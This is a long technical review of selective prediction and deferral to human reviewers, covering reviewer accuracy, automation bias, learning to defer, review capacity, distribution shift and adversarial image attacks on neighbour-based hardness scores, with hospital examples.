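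Judging by these figures, human review seems to add little here. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. If participants kept the same two accuracies on that full set, they would be right on about 60%, two percentage points more than the model.

The contrast with CIFAR-10 makes sense if the images are hard for different reasons. An attentive person can usually recognise a small photograph of a ship that confuses a network. But if an animal is a few pixels on the horizon, the image contains little evidence for either a person or a network to use. X-rays could resemble either case, depending on the disease.

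### How deferral changes the reviewer's decisions

Researchers often estimate combined error from decisions that people made before any deferral system existed. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know a model has passed them the case.

Bondi and colleagues varied the message shown next to each image. Participants were right on 58.4% of the images when they saw no message and on 61.9% when the message said only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On the images that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

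Whether showing predictions does harm depends on how often the model is right. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. At those rates, showing the prediction lowers overall accuracy only if the model is right on less than about 63% of the deferred cases. The model was right on 50% of the sample, but in the invented table the classifier classifies 85% of the patients with a score of 0.4 correctly. The researchers doubt that their results would hold for other data sets, uses or levels of expertise, so a hospital would have to test both versions.

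*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less welcome effect among 259 clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw no AI predictions for the first three patients. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw predictions for all three conditions, while the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The table gives the results for the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

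| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The researchers note that for respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

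Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The conditions with visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily. Neither could happen in the Serengeti study, because each image had only one question. Clinicians would be in the same situation at a hospital whose classifier checks X-rays for several diseases and defers on only some of them.

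Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. In one respect, the study probably makes deferral look better than it is, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. The system hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. With a real hardness score, clinicians would see some wrong predictions.

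The mix of cases in the queue also matters. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred 10% of all images but between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some people saw an even mix, while others saw a set that was either 90% or 10% smooth. People were worse at recognising whichever class was more common in their queue. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. After a long run of identical answers, people with uneven queues were more likely to switch to a wrong answer, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. This explanation comes from an exploratory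 analysis, and the participants were not experts.

Research on airport screening and mammography has found the opposite problem, where trained staff miss targets because the targets are rare. Deferral would reduce that problem for collapsed lungs but not remove it. If 3% of patients have a collapsed lung, and the hospital defers 48% of those patients and 10% of patients overall, collapsed lungs make up only about 15% of the deferred cases. It is unclear which of the two effects would be stronger for radiologists.

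Together, the three experiments show that r can change with the message, the cut-off and the mix of cases. A hospital should measure r on its real queue, for instance by slipping in past cases whose outcomes it already knows.

### Learning to defer

A rule based only on hardness sends the reviewer cases that she finds just as hard as the classifier does. Learning to defer tries to avoid this by modelling her errors as well. In the original 2018 version, which Leitão and colleagues describe, developers train two networks together. One classifies the input, and the other chooses who decides. The loss for each training case is:

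- the classifier's usual loss, if the classifier decides
- 1 if the reviewer was wrong and 0 if she was right, plus a fixed charge for the review, if she decides

The second network learns to send a case to the reviewer when her expected loss is lower than the classifier's. The classifier can then specialise in the cases it keeps.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible rule for several reviewers when reviews are free. The rule compares the probability of the most likely class with each reviewer's chance of being right about the input, and assigns the decision to the classifier or reviewer with the highest value. In the invented table, the classifier is right for 85% of the patients with a score of 0.4 and the reviewer for 80%, so the classifier decides those cases. At a score of 0.6, the classifier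 is right for 60% and the reviewer for 80%, so the reviewer decides.

The main obstacle is that the method needs a reviewer's decision for every training case, but a hospital that already defers hard cases to reviewers has their decisions only for those cases. Developers can train a model to fill in the missing decisions, but Leitão and colleagues argue that this fails when the reviewed cases differ systematically from the rest, as they do here. For the same reason, the hospital can't easily update the system with data collected after deployment. With several reviewers, the method may need a decision from each of them on every case.

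Training the two networks together also makes the classifier unreliable on the cases it would hand over, so it can't give the reviewer a useful second opinion or take over when she is away. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) cover a two-stage alternative, in which developers fix the classifier first and then learn only the rule for choosing who decides. They allow a different cost for each expert and prove guarantees for both the joint and two-stage versions. The two-stage version seems the better fit for a hospital, because its classifier still works without the reviewers.

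Adding reviewers can make learning to defer worse. Many methods score the classes and the experts on one shared scale. Montreuil and colleagues show that with one common loss function, a case that six of eight experts get right carries seven times the usual weight in training. Such cases tend to be easy, so training gives too little weight to the hard ones, where the choice of who decides matters most. Their method estimates each expert's accuracy separately.

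On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, the new system reached about 91.9% accuracy, roughly one point more than a classifier alone. One older method's accuracy fell from 86.0% with 8 experts to 78.3% with 32. On a data set of forest types, with five other models as the experts, the new system reached 93.4%, compared with 92.9% for a separately trained classifier, but the classifier inside the system reached 94.1%. If these figures cover the same inputs, the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred.

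Gains of this size may not justify collecting a reviewer's decision on every training case. It takes less work to collect reviewers' decisions on a few hundred held-out cases, estimate r for each level of the hardness score, and apply the cost rule from the start of this section. This method ignores differences between patients with the same score, but it needs no new model.

### Planning for a fixed review budget

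*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) simulates how much a given amount of review can achieve. The system has two cut-offs on the predicted probability of the positive class. It rejects cases below the lower one, accepts cases above the upper one and sends those in between to a person. The user sets a review budget, and the procedure searches for the pair of cut-offs that performs best within it.

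One simulation used 10,000 artificial probabilities, most of them near 0 or 1, and tested 900 pairs of cut-offs with 100 runs each. With 20% of the cases reviewed, the best F1 score was about 0.93. Reviewing more cases raised the score further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The best cases to review for accuracy are those with probabilities nearest to 0.5, but the best range for F1 can be centred elsewhere.

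The simulation assumes perfectly calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers, so reviewing more cases never adds errors. If p is the predicted probability, a perfect review prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. If reviewers err at rate r, a review reduces the expected number of errors by that probability minus r. When r is 20%, reviewing a case with p below 0.2 or above 0.8 therefore adds errors on average. The curve would rise, level off and then fall, as it does in the table of combined errors.

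Muric and Minton also applied the procedure to their own system for matching records that refer to the same entity. They reported an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of cases reviewed. They had no true labels for these records, so they calculated the F1 from the system's predicted probabilities. An overconfident classifier would get a high F1 this way even if it made many mistakes. A hospital that uses the procedure should replace the predicted probabilities with error rates from held-out cases, for both the classifier and the reviewers.

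### When the queue exceeds capacity

Bondi and colleagues' deferral rule maximises accuracy subject to a cap on the share of images deferred. Deferring 1% would leave people about 1,000 images a month to check, which would take at most three hours. They compare this with 302 hours for checking all 109,000 images. But the 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds per image, and they estimate that easy images take one second. At that speed, the full check would take about 30 hours.

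A cap on the average share of patients deferred does not prevent a backlog. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a day and defers 18% of them, or 36, but its radiologists can review only 30. The backlog grows by six patients a day and reaches 120 after 20 days, which is four days of work. Even if the average load matched capacity, the backlog would tend to grow, because radiologists can't save spare time from a quiet day for a busy one. The hospital has to set the cut-off so that the average load stays below capacity.

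It also needs a rule for cases that exceed the reviewers' capacity. Suppose the cut-off is 0.4, so that 180 of the 1,000 patients in the table go to review, but the reviewers can take only 100 and the classifier decides the rest. If the reviewers take the patients with the highest scores, the combined error is 4.5%. If they take patients in order of arrival, and hard cases are spread evenly through the day, the error is about 5.8%. Ranking the queue requires no extra reviews, though patients whose condition could quickly become dangerous should come first whatever their score.

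Learning-to-defer methods usually ignore how many cases each reviewer can handle. Leitão and colleagues note that these methods choose the best decision-maker for each case separately. If one fraud analyst is better than all her colleagues, the methods send her every case, when she should get only those her colleagues would most likely get wrong.

The remaining option is for reviewers to work faster or longer, which may raise r. Pesenti and colleagues found no change in accuracy over 150 images, but a radiologist's shift is much longer than that. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with reviewers whose accuracy changes over time and cites work on fatigue. A hospital can check whether workload raises r by comparing r on busy and quiet days. If rushed reviewers err on 35% of patients with a score of 0.6, each review of those patients prevents only 0.05 errors instead of 0.2.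 If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the hospital should then leave those patients to the classifier on busy days. An attacker who deliberately flooded the queue could force the same choice.

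## Testing the rule under distribution shift

The hospital chose its cut-off on held-out patients, so the accepted error it measured applies only to patients like them. The conformal guarantee has the same limit. New scanners, diseases and admission policies can make later patients different, and the effect on a deferral rule depends on what has changed.

*The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the labels stays the same, from concept drift, where that relationship changes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) adds semantic shift, which typically means that new classes appear. The proportions of the existing classes can also change.

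The table shows four such changes applied to the 1,000 invented patients from earlier sections. In every row, the hospital defers patients with a prediction disagreement of 0.6 or higher.

| Change | Deferral rate | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.8% |
| More patients fall where the classes overlap | 20% | 5.5% |
| 50 extra patients have a disease absent from the training data | 9.5% | 7.9% |
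| The share of patients who need a bed rises from 50% to 80% | 10% | 3.8% |
| A new admission policy reverses the right answer for 40 patients | 10% | 7.2% |

### What each change does to neighbour disagreement

When more patients fall where the classes overlap, their neighbours have mixed labels and prediction disagreement rises. In the hypothetical case in the table, 400 patients now score 0, 200 score 0.2, 200 score 0.4, and 100 fall in each of the two highest groups, while the error rate at each score is unchanged. The rule defers twice as many patients, as it should, but accepted error still doubles because many more of the accepted patients score 0.4, where the classifier is wrong 15% of the time. To bring accepted error back below 2.8%, the hospital would have to lower the cut-off to 0.4 and review 40% of its patients.

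Neighbour disagreement can fail completely when an input is far from all the stored examples, as with the blank image from a faulty scanner. Suppose the stored patients have oxygen levels between 85 and 99, and everyone below 90 needed a bed. A broken sensor then records a level of 20. The five nearest stored patients are those with the lowest levels, who all needed a bed, and the classifier also predicts "bed". Prediction disagreement and neighbour entropy are therefore both 0. This will often happen because the neighbours of a remote input come from the edge of the data, where a single class may dominate.

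A new class causes the same problem. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, by Kalai and Kanade, cites work by Fang and colleagues that found visible signs of COVID-19 in many lung scans. A model trained on scans from before 2019 could not have learned those signs. A classifier can only choose among the classes it knows, so it is wrong about every patient from a new one. Such a patient's kDN would be 1, but the hospital can't compute it. In the table, the 50 new patients all have neighbours who agree with the prediction, and accepted error nearly triples while the deferral rate falls slightly.

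A change in class proportions leaves each patient's score the same but changes the chance of error at that score. The table assumes that the rule originally deferred 50 of the 500 patients who needed a bed and 50 of the 500 who didn't, and that 20 of the 25 accepted errors were patients who needed a bed. If the patients within each class are like the earlier ones, the deferral and error rates for each class stay the same. With 800 patients who need a bed and 200 who don't, the rule accepts 32 + 2 = 34 errors and still defers 100 patients. If only 20% of patients needed a bed, it would accept 16 errors and accepted error would fall to 1.8%.

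The effect on a single prediction can be much larger. Suppose that half of the stored patients needed a bed but only a fifth of new patients do. To correct for this, the hospital can weight each neighbour by her class's new share divided by its old share. A neighbour who needed a bed counts as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and one who went home counts as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If three of a patient's ten neighbours needed a bed, her estimated chance of needing one is 1.2/(1.2 + 11.2), or about 10%, instead of 30%. If seven did, it is 2.8/(2.8 + 4.8), or about 37%, instead of 70%.

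A classifier trained on the old proportions would probably predict "home" for the patient with three such neighbours and "bed" for the one with seven. Both predictions have a disagreement of 0.3, but the first is now wrong 10% of the time and the second 63%. This is another reason to set a separate cut-off for each predicted class.

The last change is the hardest to detect. Suppose the hospital used to admit everyone with an oxygen level below 94 and now admits only those below 92. A patient with a level of 93 has ten close neighbours who all got a bed, and the classifier predicts "bed". The prediction is now wrong, but neither her record nor the stored labels show this, so any score based on them would be the same as before the policy changed.

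The hospital needs new labels to catch these errors, but it doesn't need to retrain the classifier first. If it replaces the stored patients with recent ones, the neighbours' labels will reflect the new policy and differ from the classifier's outdated predictions, so prediction disagreement will rise. Neighbour entropy will stay at 0 because the new labels agree with one another. This is a good reason to prefer prediction disagreement where policies or treatments change often.

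### Neighbour distance as a check for novelty

The hospital could easily catch the broken sensor by checking distance. The nearest stored patient is 65 points away, while a typical patient has neighbours within a point or two. The hospital can therefore defer a patient if her prediction disagreement reaches the cut-off or if her neighbours are too far away.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a simple way to do this for images. It takes the internal features from the network's second-to-last layer, scales each image's features to length 1, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image. If that distance is above a limit, the image counts as unfamiliar. After the scaling, the distance depends only on the angle θ between two sets of features:

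distance = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

It runs from 0, for features that point in the same direction, to 2, for features that point in opposite directions.

*On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) points out that the limit can be set without any examples of unfamiliar inputs. The hospital can measure the distances for held-out familiar patients and put the limit at, say, the 99th percentile. In the invented example, this would defer at most 10 more of the original 1,000 patients. If the 50 patients with the new disease were all beyond the limit, accepted error would return to about 2.8%. If the network's features placed them near ordinary patients, the limit would not help.

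The closest published test of prediction disagreement under shift combines it with distance. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, adjust a language model's confidence with this weight:

weight = α × (average of exp(−d/τ) over the neighbours) + λ × (share of neighbours with the predicted label + b)

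Here d is the distance to a neighbour, and the method fits α, τ, λ and b on validation data. The share of neighbours with the predicted label is one minus prediction disagreement. The method multiplies the model's raw class scores by the weight before turning them into probabilities. A small weight makes the probabilities more equal, which lowers confidence without changing the prediction.

The researchers trained models on three tasks and tested them on familiar and shifted text, using 32 neighbours. The table shows how far each score's risk-coverage curve was from the curve for the best possible ranking of the same predictions, averaged over five runs. Lower values are better.

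| Training text → test text | Plain confidence | With distance | With distance and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → film reviews | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Film reviews → restaurant reviews | 11.8 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Sentence pairs → same collection | 31.3 | 30.2 | 23.8 |
| Sentence pairs → another collection | 37.6 | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| Broadcast news → broadcast news | 21.9 | 17.6 | 20.1 |
| Broadcast news → newswire | 81.5 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
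| Broadcast news → telephone calls | 76.1 | 65.4 | 71.8 |

Adding the neighbours' labels improved the ranking on both familiar and shifted text for the reviews and the sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On the restaurant reviews, the labels lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.82 to 0.72 but that of correct ones only from 0.95 to 0.93, which makes the two easier for a deferral rule to separate. However, the full method's advantage over existing methods was statistically significant only on the familiar text. On the news tasks, where the model finds names of people and places, distance helped but the labels made the ranking worse. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that having many classes, or classes of uneven size, may be the cause.

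The formula also shows why a separate limit on distance is safer. In the paper's illustration, α and λ are 0.5, τ is 1 and b is 0.1. A prediction whose neighbours are at distance 0 and all agree gets a weight of 1.05. If the neighbours agree but are extremely far away, the distance term falls to almost zero, but the weight is still 0.55. If a two-class model's raw scores differ by 6, the lower weight reduces its confidence only from 99.8% to 96.4%, so the broken sensor's reading could still avoid review. With a separate limit, the reading would be deferred however strongly the neighbours agreed.

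Hashimoto and colleagues also tested whether the adjusted confidence could distinguish restaurant reviews from film reviews. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of the film reviews, the adjusted confidence accepted 73.6% of the restaurant reviews, compared with 75.9% when the weight used distance alone and 82.5% for plain confidence. Detection was poor, but the shift was mild. Both kinds of review express the same two sentiments in similar words, so many of the accepted predictions may have been right.

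### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A hospital wants to find wrong predictions, but a distance limit flags unfamiliar inputs, even ones the classifier gets right. If every image from a new scanner is a little unusual but the classifier handles them well, a tight limit would send them all to a radiologist unnecessarily. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, make the same objection to judging deferral by how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They instead count all errors together, whether on familiar inputs, inputs from unknown classes, or altered inputs from known classes.

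One of their tests mixed 50,000 photographs from ImageNet with 17,256 photographs of things outside its 1,000 classes. The classifier was right about 88.8% of the ImageNet photographs and necessarily wrong about all the others, so its overall error rate was about 34%. As the researchers raised the confidence cut-off and rejected more photographs, the error rate among the accepted photographs at first fell and then rose again, almost to its starting level when very few were left. The photographs with the highest confidence therefore included many that the classifier could not get right.

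Neighbour distance didn't have this problem. But Liang and colleagues found it very sensitive to k, the task and the classifier, and they used k = 2 because it gave the best results. A hospital that picked k before seeing any shifted data might do worse.

The researchers' own scores also avoided the problem. The simpler one is the margin between the two highest raw class scores. Suppose a network gives one patient raw scores of 10, 9 and 0 for three classes, and another patient 10, 8.5 and 8.5. Confidence is 0.73 for the first patient and 0.69 for the second. Doubling all the raw scores changes no predictions, but confidence becomes 0.88 and 0.91, which reverses the patients' ranking. The margin is larger for the second patient both before and after doubling.

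The margin and neighbour disagreement can both miss errors that lie far from a class boundary. In a simulation with four classes, the researchers moved each point by a random amount. Small moves left most errors near the boundaries, where the margin is small, and the margin ranked them better than confidence did. Larger moves put many points deep inside other classes, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. The neighbours of such a point would mostly agree with the wrong prediction, so neighbour disagreement would be low despite the error.

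*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measured how rankings deteriorate as shift grows. Its tests used artificial data that had been sheared, rotated and moved; small photographs with five levels of corruption; and cancer images from a different hospital system. For each, it compared the accuracy at every coverage level with that of a perfect ranking, which would place all the errors last. The gap widened as the shift became more severe. Lower accuracy on unfamiliar data does not fully explain this, because the perfect ranking has the same number of errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* presents results from the same line of work and concludes that deferral needs either a more robust ranking or a separate check for shift.

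Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a check for unfamiliar cases into a deferral system for detecting bank fraud. The system estimates how densely the training data of each class surround a new case. If the density is below the limit for every class, the case goes straight to a human expert. Otherwise, a learning-to-defer method chooses between the classifier and the experts. When unfamiliar cases become more common than expected, the system reserves more of the experts' limited time for them.

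Pearson reports that this system outperformed learning to defer alone, especially when the data changed over time. The design is consistent with the argument for two separate checks, though it uses density instead of neighbour distance. The evidence is limited because the million records were synthetic versions of bank applications. The system also relies on experts being better than the model on unfamiliar cases. A hospital would need to test whether this is true of its doctors, because a new disease may confuse them too.

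### Hardness filtering on later patients and at another hospital

The dengue and COVID-19 tests by Valeriano and colleagues also involved distribution shift, because the new patients came from a later year or another hospital. These tests evaluate deferral by hardness only indirectly, since the rejection rule used calibrated confidence. The researchers note that this rule targets ambiguous cases, and they leave novel ones to future work.

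The researchers compared two ways to choose which training examples to filter out: instance hardness, and each example's influence on a simple model's errors. They also compared two ways to reject predictions, using either the classifier's confidence or an uncertainty estimate from a collection of models. For each of the four pairs, they tried filtering alone, rejection alone and both together. A version with neither brought the total to 13 configurations. They set the thresholds using the cost function described earlier, with weights of 4, 1 and 1.

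The researchers trained the dengue model on 29,920 patients from 2023 and tested it on 14,345 from early 2024, a year when cases rose nationwide. They trained the COVID-19 model on 1,432 patients at one São Paulo hospital and tested it on 185 at another. The study reports results separately for each class, so the overall figures below are calculated from those results and each class's share of patients.

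| Test | Training examples removed | Reject if | Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, 2023 to 2024 | none | never | 100% | 22.9% |
| | none | confidence below 0.94 | 38% | 12.5% |
| | none | confidence below 0.82 | 75% | 17.5% |
| | hardest 10% | confidence below 0.94 | 84% | 19.6% |
| COVID-19, hospital to hospital | none | never | 100% | 29.7% |
| | none | confidence below 0.58 | 90% | 29.5% |
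| | hardest 31% | confidence below 0.88 | 87% | 26.1% |
| | none | certainty of the collection below 0.66 | 39% | 15.3% |

Valeriano and colleagues conclude that filtering and rejection work best together, because the combination accepts far more patients than rejection alone at the same cut-off. But filtering raised the dengue model's average confidence from 0.867 to 0.955, so more patients would pass any given cut-off even if the model ranked them no better. A fairer comparison would have both approaches accept the same share of patients.

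At a cut-off of 0.82, the unfiltered model accepted 75% of the patients with an error rate of 17.5%. If it also accepted a random third of the remaining patients, its coverage would reach 84% and its error rate on accepted patients would be about 19.7%, practically the same as the filtered model's 19.6%. Choosing the extra patients by confidence would probably produce fewer errors. On the dengue data, then, it seems that lowering the cut-off would have provided at least as much benefit as removing hard examples.

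The COVID-19 result looks better for filtering, but it depends on very few patients. The filtered model correctly classified 119 of the 161 patients it accepted, and the unfiltered model 117 of 166, a difference that can easily arise by chance. The collection of models had a lower error rate but left more than 60% of the patients to doctors. At a stricter cut-off, it accepted only 38 patients and classified all of them correctly, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 7.6%.

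A third case study used 21,506 requests to see a specialist. The researchers split them at random, so the test involved no shift. The combined method rejected about 8% of the requests, and the error rate on the rest was less than a percentage point lower than with no rejection. The model now handles some real requests in Brazil's public health system, under close monitoring.

In the dengue test, the share of patients who needed hospital care also fell, from 47.4% in 2023 to 39.7% in 2024. If nothing else had changed, a patient given a 50% chance of needing care based on the 2023 data would have had a 42% chance in 2024. The tables include results only for the new patients, so they don't show how much the error rate on accepted cases changed between development and use. Hospitals need that comparison to judge whether a cut-off still works.

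### What theory can guarantee

No classifier can guarantee accuracy on arbitrary new data if it has to decide every case. If the new patients resemble none of the training patients, the training labels may be compatible with either answer for them. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee requires either assumptions about the shift or permission not to act on some inputs.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) builds on PQ-learning, a 2020 framework in which P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the new ones. The goal is to make few errors on Q while rejecting few inputs from P. The method can't guarantee a low rejection rate on Q, because Q may be completely different from P. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when the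 distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

The Slice-and-Dice algorithm divides the inputs by predicted class. Within each class, it trains further classifiers to tell new inputs from training inputs, and rejects those that are clearly new. This helps because a simple classifier that can't separate new inputs from training inputs across all the data may still do so within one predicted class. A hospital could try this by training a model to distinguish last month's "healthy" X-rays from the "healthy" X-rays in its training set. The model would have to be fairly simple, since a flexible one might learn to recognise images from a new scanner and reject them all.

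Kalai and Kanade's second paper, which also appeared in 2021, gives each rejection a fixed cost α, with an error costing 1. Their method considers every rule that fits the training labels perfectly and could therefore be the true one. It then chooses which new inputs to reject so that the total cost is as low as possible under the worst of these rules. On average, the cost per input is at most:

α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

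Here n is both the number of training examples and the number of new inputs, and d measures how flexible the permitted rules are. Suppose we count a review as one tenth as bad as an error, and 10% of new patients belong to a group absent from the training data while the rest are unchanged. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For a linear rule on nine features, d is 10, so with 10,000 training patients the second term is about 0.03. For a large neural network, d is so high that the bound is usually useless.

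The guarantee requires the same rule to determine the labels before and after the shift, so it doesn't cover the new admission policy. For classification, it also assumes that the inputs determine the labels exactly, which excludes patients with identical records but different outcomes. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled new inputs, which a hospital would have after a few weeks at a new site. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds for any covariate shift and even for some attacks. It applies only to this method, not to a cut-off on neighbour disagreement.

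*Learning When to Stop* mentions a stricter model, in which the system may reject the entire new distribution. For a hospital, this would mean switching the classifier off at a new site until enough local labels are available. That may be the best choice when most patients there are beyond the distance limit.

### Testing before and during use

The hospital should first hold out data by time or by site. It can train the classifier, build the reference set and choose both cut-offs on patients from 2024 and earlier, then test the fixed rule on patients from 2025. If it has data from several hospitals, it can hold out one hospital at a time. A random split would put patients from the same period and the same scanners on both sides, and so hide the shift the test is meant to measure.

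The next step is to compute coverage and accepted error on the held-out period or site, keeping the cut-offs fixed, and compare them with the development values. The hospital should do this for each predicted class and for important groups, such as patients from a new clinic. It can then add some local patients to the reference set and repeat the test on the rest. If accepted error falls at the same coverage, updating the reference set may be enough; otherwise, the classifier probably needs retraining.

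Once the system is in use, the deferral rate is easy to monitor because it requires no labels. A hospital with 1,400 patients a week and a 10% deferral rate should expect about 140 deferrals a week, and between 118 and 162 in most weeks. A count outside this range is a reason to look for a cause. The hospital should track deferrals for high disagreement separately from those for large distance, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other.

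A deferral rule can stop working while its deferral rate stays the same. In the table at the start of this section, accepted error rose to 7.2% after the policy change while the deferral rate stayed at exactly 10%. The hospital can't detect this from the deferred cases, because the new errors are among the patients nobody reviewed. It has to pick accepted cases at random and find the right answer for each, from later outcomes or from a doctor who hasn't seen the prediction.

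The sample has to be fairly large. If accepted error is still 2.8%, a sample of 300 accepted cases will contain about 8 errors, with only a 2% to 3% chance of 15 or more. If accepted error has risen to 7.9%, as with the new disease, the chance of finding at least 15 is about 98%. An 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 2.8% to 3.8%, would require about 1,900 labelled cases, so a small hospital may need to pool samples over many months.

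## Testing against attacks that ignore the hardness check

Distribution shift is usually accidental, whereas an attacker deliberately alters images to make the classifier err. The simplest attacker knows the classifier but not the deferral rule, and so doesn't try to keep the hardness score low. A rule that fails to defer this attacker's images is very unlikely to catch those of an attacker who knows the rule.

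Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps and are usually stronger. The L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction. People often can't see the difference between the original and altered images.

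### What happens to the neighbours

Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph of a cat, and the photograph's ten nearest neighbours also show cats. An attacker changes the pixels slightly, and the network predicts "dog". The altered photograph's hardness scores depend on the space in which its neighbours are found.

| Image and where to look | Neighbours | kDN | Neighbour entropy (nats) | Prediction disagreement |
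|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, any layer | 10 cats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered, early layer | 10 cats | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered, middle layer | 6 cats, 4 dogs | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Altered, late layer | 10 dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an attack makes the classifier mislabel an image of a cat. The attack hardly changes the image's representation in an early layer, so its neighbours there are still cats. None of them has the predicted label, so prediction disagreement is 1 and the image goes to a person. Neighbour entropy is 0 because the neighbours all share one label, so a rule based on entropy accepts the wrong prediction. This is a strong reason to prefer prediction disagreement where attacks are possible.

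In a late layer, both scores are 0, so either rule accepts the image. The network computes its prediction from its last features, so an image that it classifies as a dog with high confidence usually has features like a dog's. Only kDN is high, but computing it requires the true label.

Forged signatures have the same problem. *A white-box analysis on the writer-independent dichotomy transformation* (2020) uses kDN to study signature verification. It explains that good forgeries tend to have a higher kDN than bad ones because more of their neighbours are genuine signatures. A bank that doesn't know a signature is forged would only see that it resembles genuine ones.

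The size of an attacker's change also affects the hardness score. *Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) describes how, as an attacker moves an image from one class to another, the image first becomes a hard example of its own class, and then its features turn towards the other class. A small change may therefore raise the score, while a larger one can lower it again.

### A direct test of prediction disagreement

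Nobody seems to have published a test of a cut-off on kDN or neighbour entropy against altered inputs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) uses a form of kDN to find training examples whose labels an attacker has changed. A hospital could use this method to check its reference set, but it wouldn't reveal an altered X-ray.

*Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks* (Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction disagreement directly, under another name. It scored each prediction by the share of the image's neighbours with the predicted label, which is one minus prediction disagreement, and rejected predictions that scored below a cut-off.

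The researchers first attacked OverFeat, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took one correctly classified photograph from each class, altered it with FGSM and with L-BFGS, and looked up its 1,000 nearest training images. They set the cut-off so that the rule wrongly accepted altered images at the same rate as it wrongly rejected unaltered, correctly classified ones. With the best features, the rule was right 86.4% of the time against L-BFGS and 83.4% against FGSM, so the false-alarm rates were about 14% and 17%.

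These rates would be a burden if attacks were rare. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays are altered. A rule with 86.4% accuracy would catch about 9 of them and defer about 135 unaltered ones. Carrara and colleagues also tried a more lenient cut-off with a version of the score that gives closer neighbours more weight. It caught over 50% of the L-BFGS images and over 40% of the FGSM ones, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of the correctly classified photographs. At those rates, the hospital would catch about 5 altered X-rays and have at most 20 false alarms. But the same cut-off caught only about 10% of the network's natural errors, so it couldn't replace a cut-off chosen for hard cases.

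The second experiment used a more recent network, InceptionV3, and compared its layers. The table gives results for the unweighted score, from an early layer to the last one tested. The iterative attack repeats FGSM in 20 small steps.

| Layer | Accuracy against FGSM | Accuracy against iterative attack | Natural errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed 5b | 53.0% | 54.4% | 35.4% |
| mixed 6a | 62.6% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
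| mixed 6d | 70.9% | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| mixed 7a | 73.0% | 77.2% | 71.4% |
| mixed 7c | 74.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% |

Early layers don't separate the classes well, so the neighbours' labels there carry little information. In the last layer, the check detects the iterative attack hardly better than guessing, as the cat example suggests. The best layer for detecting this attack lies in between.

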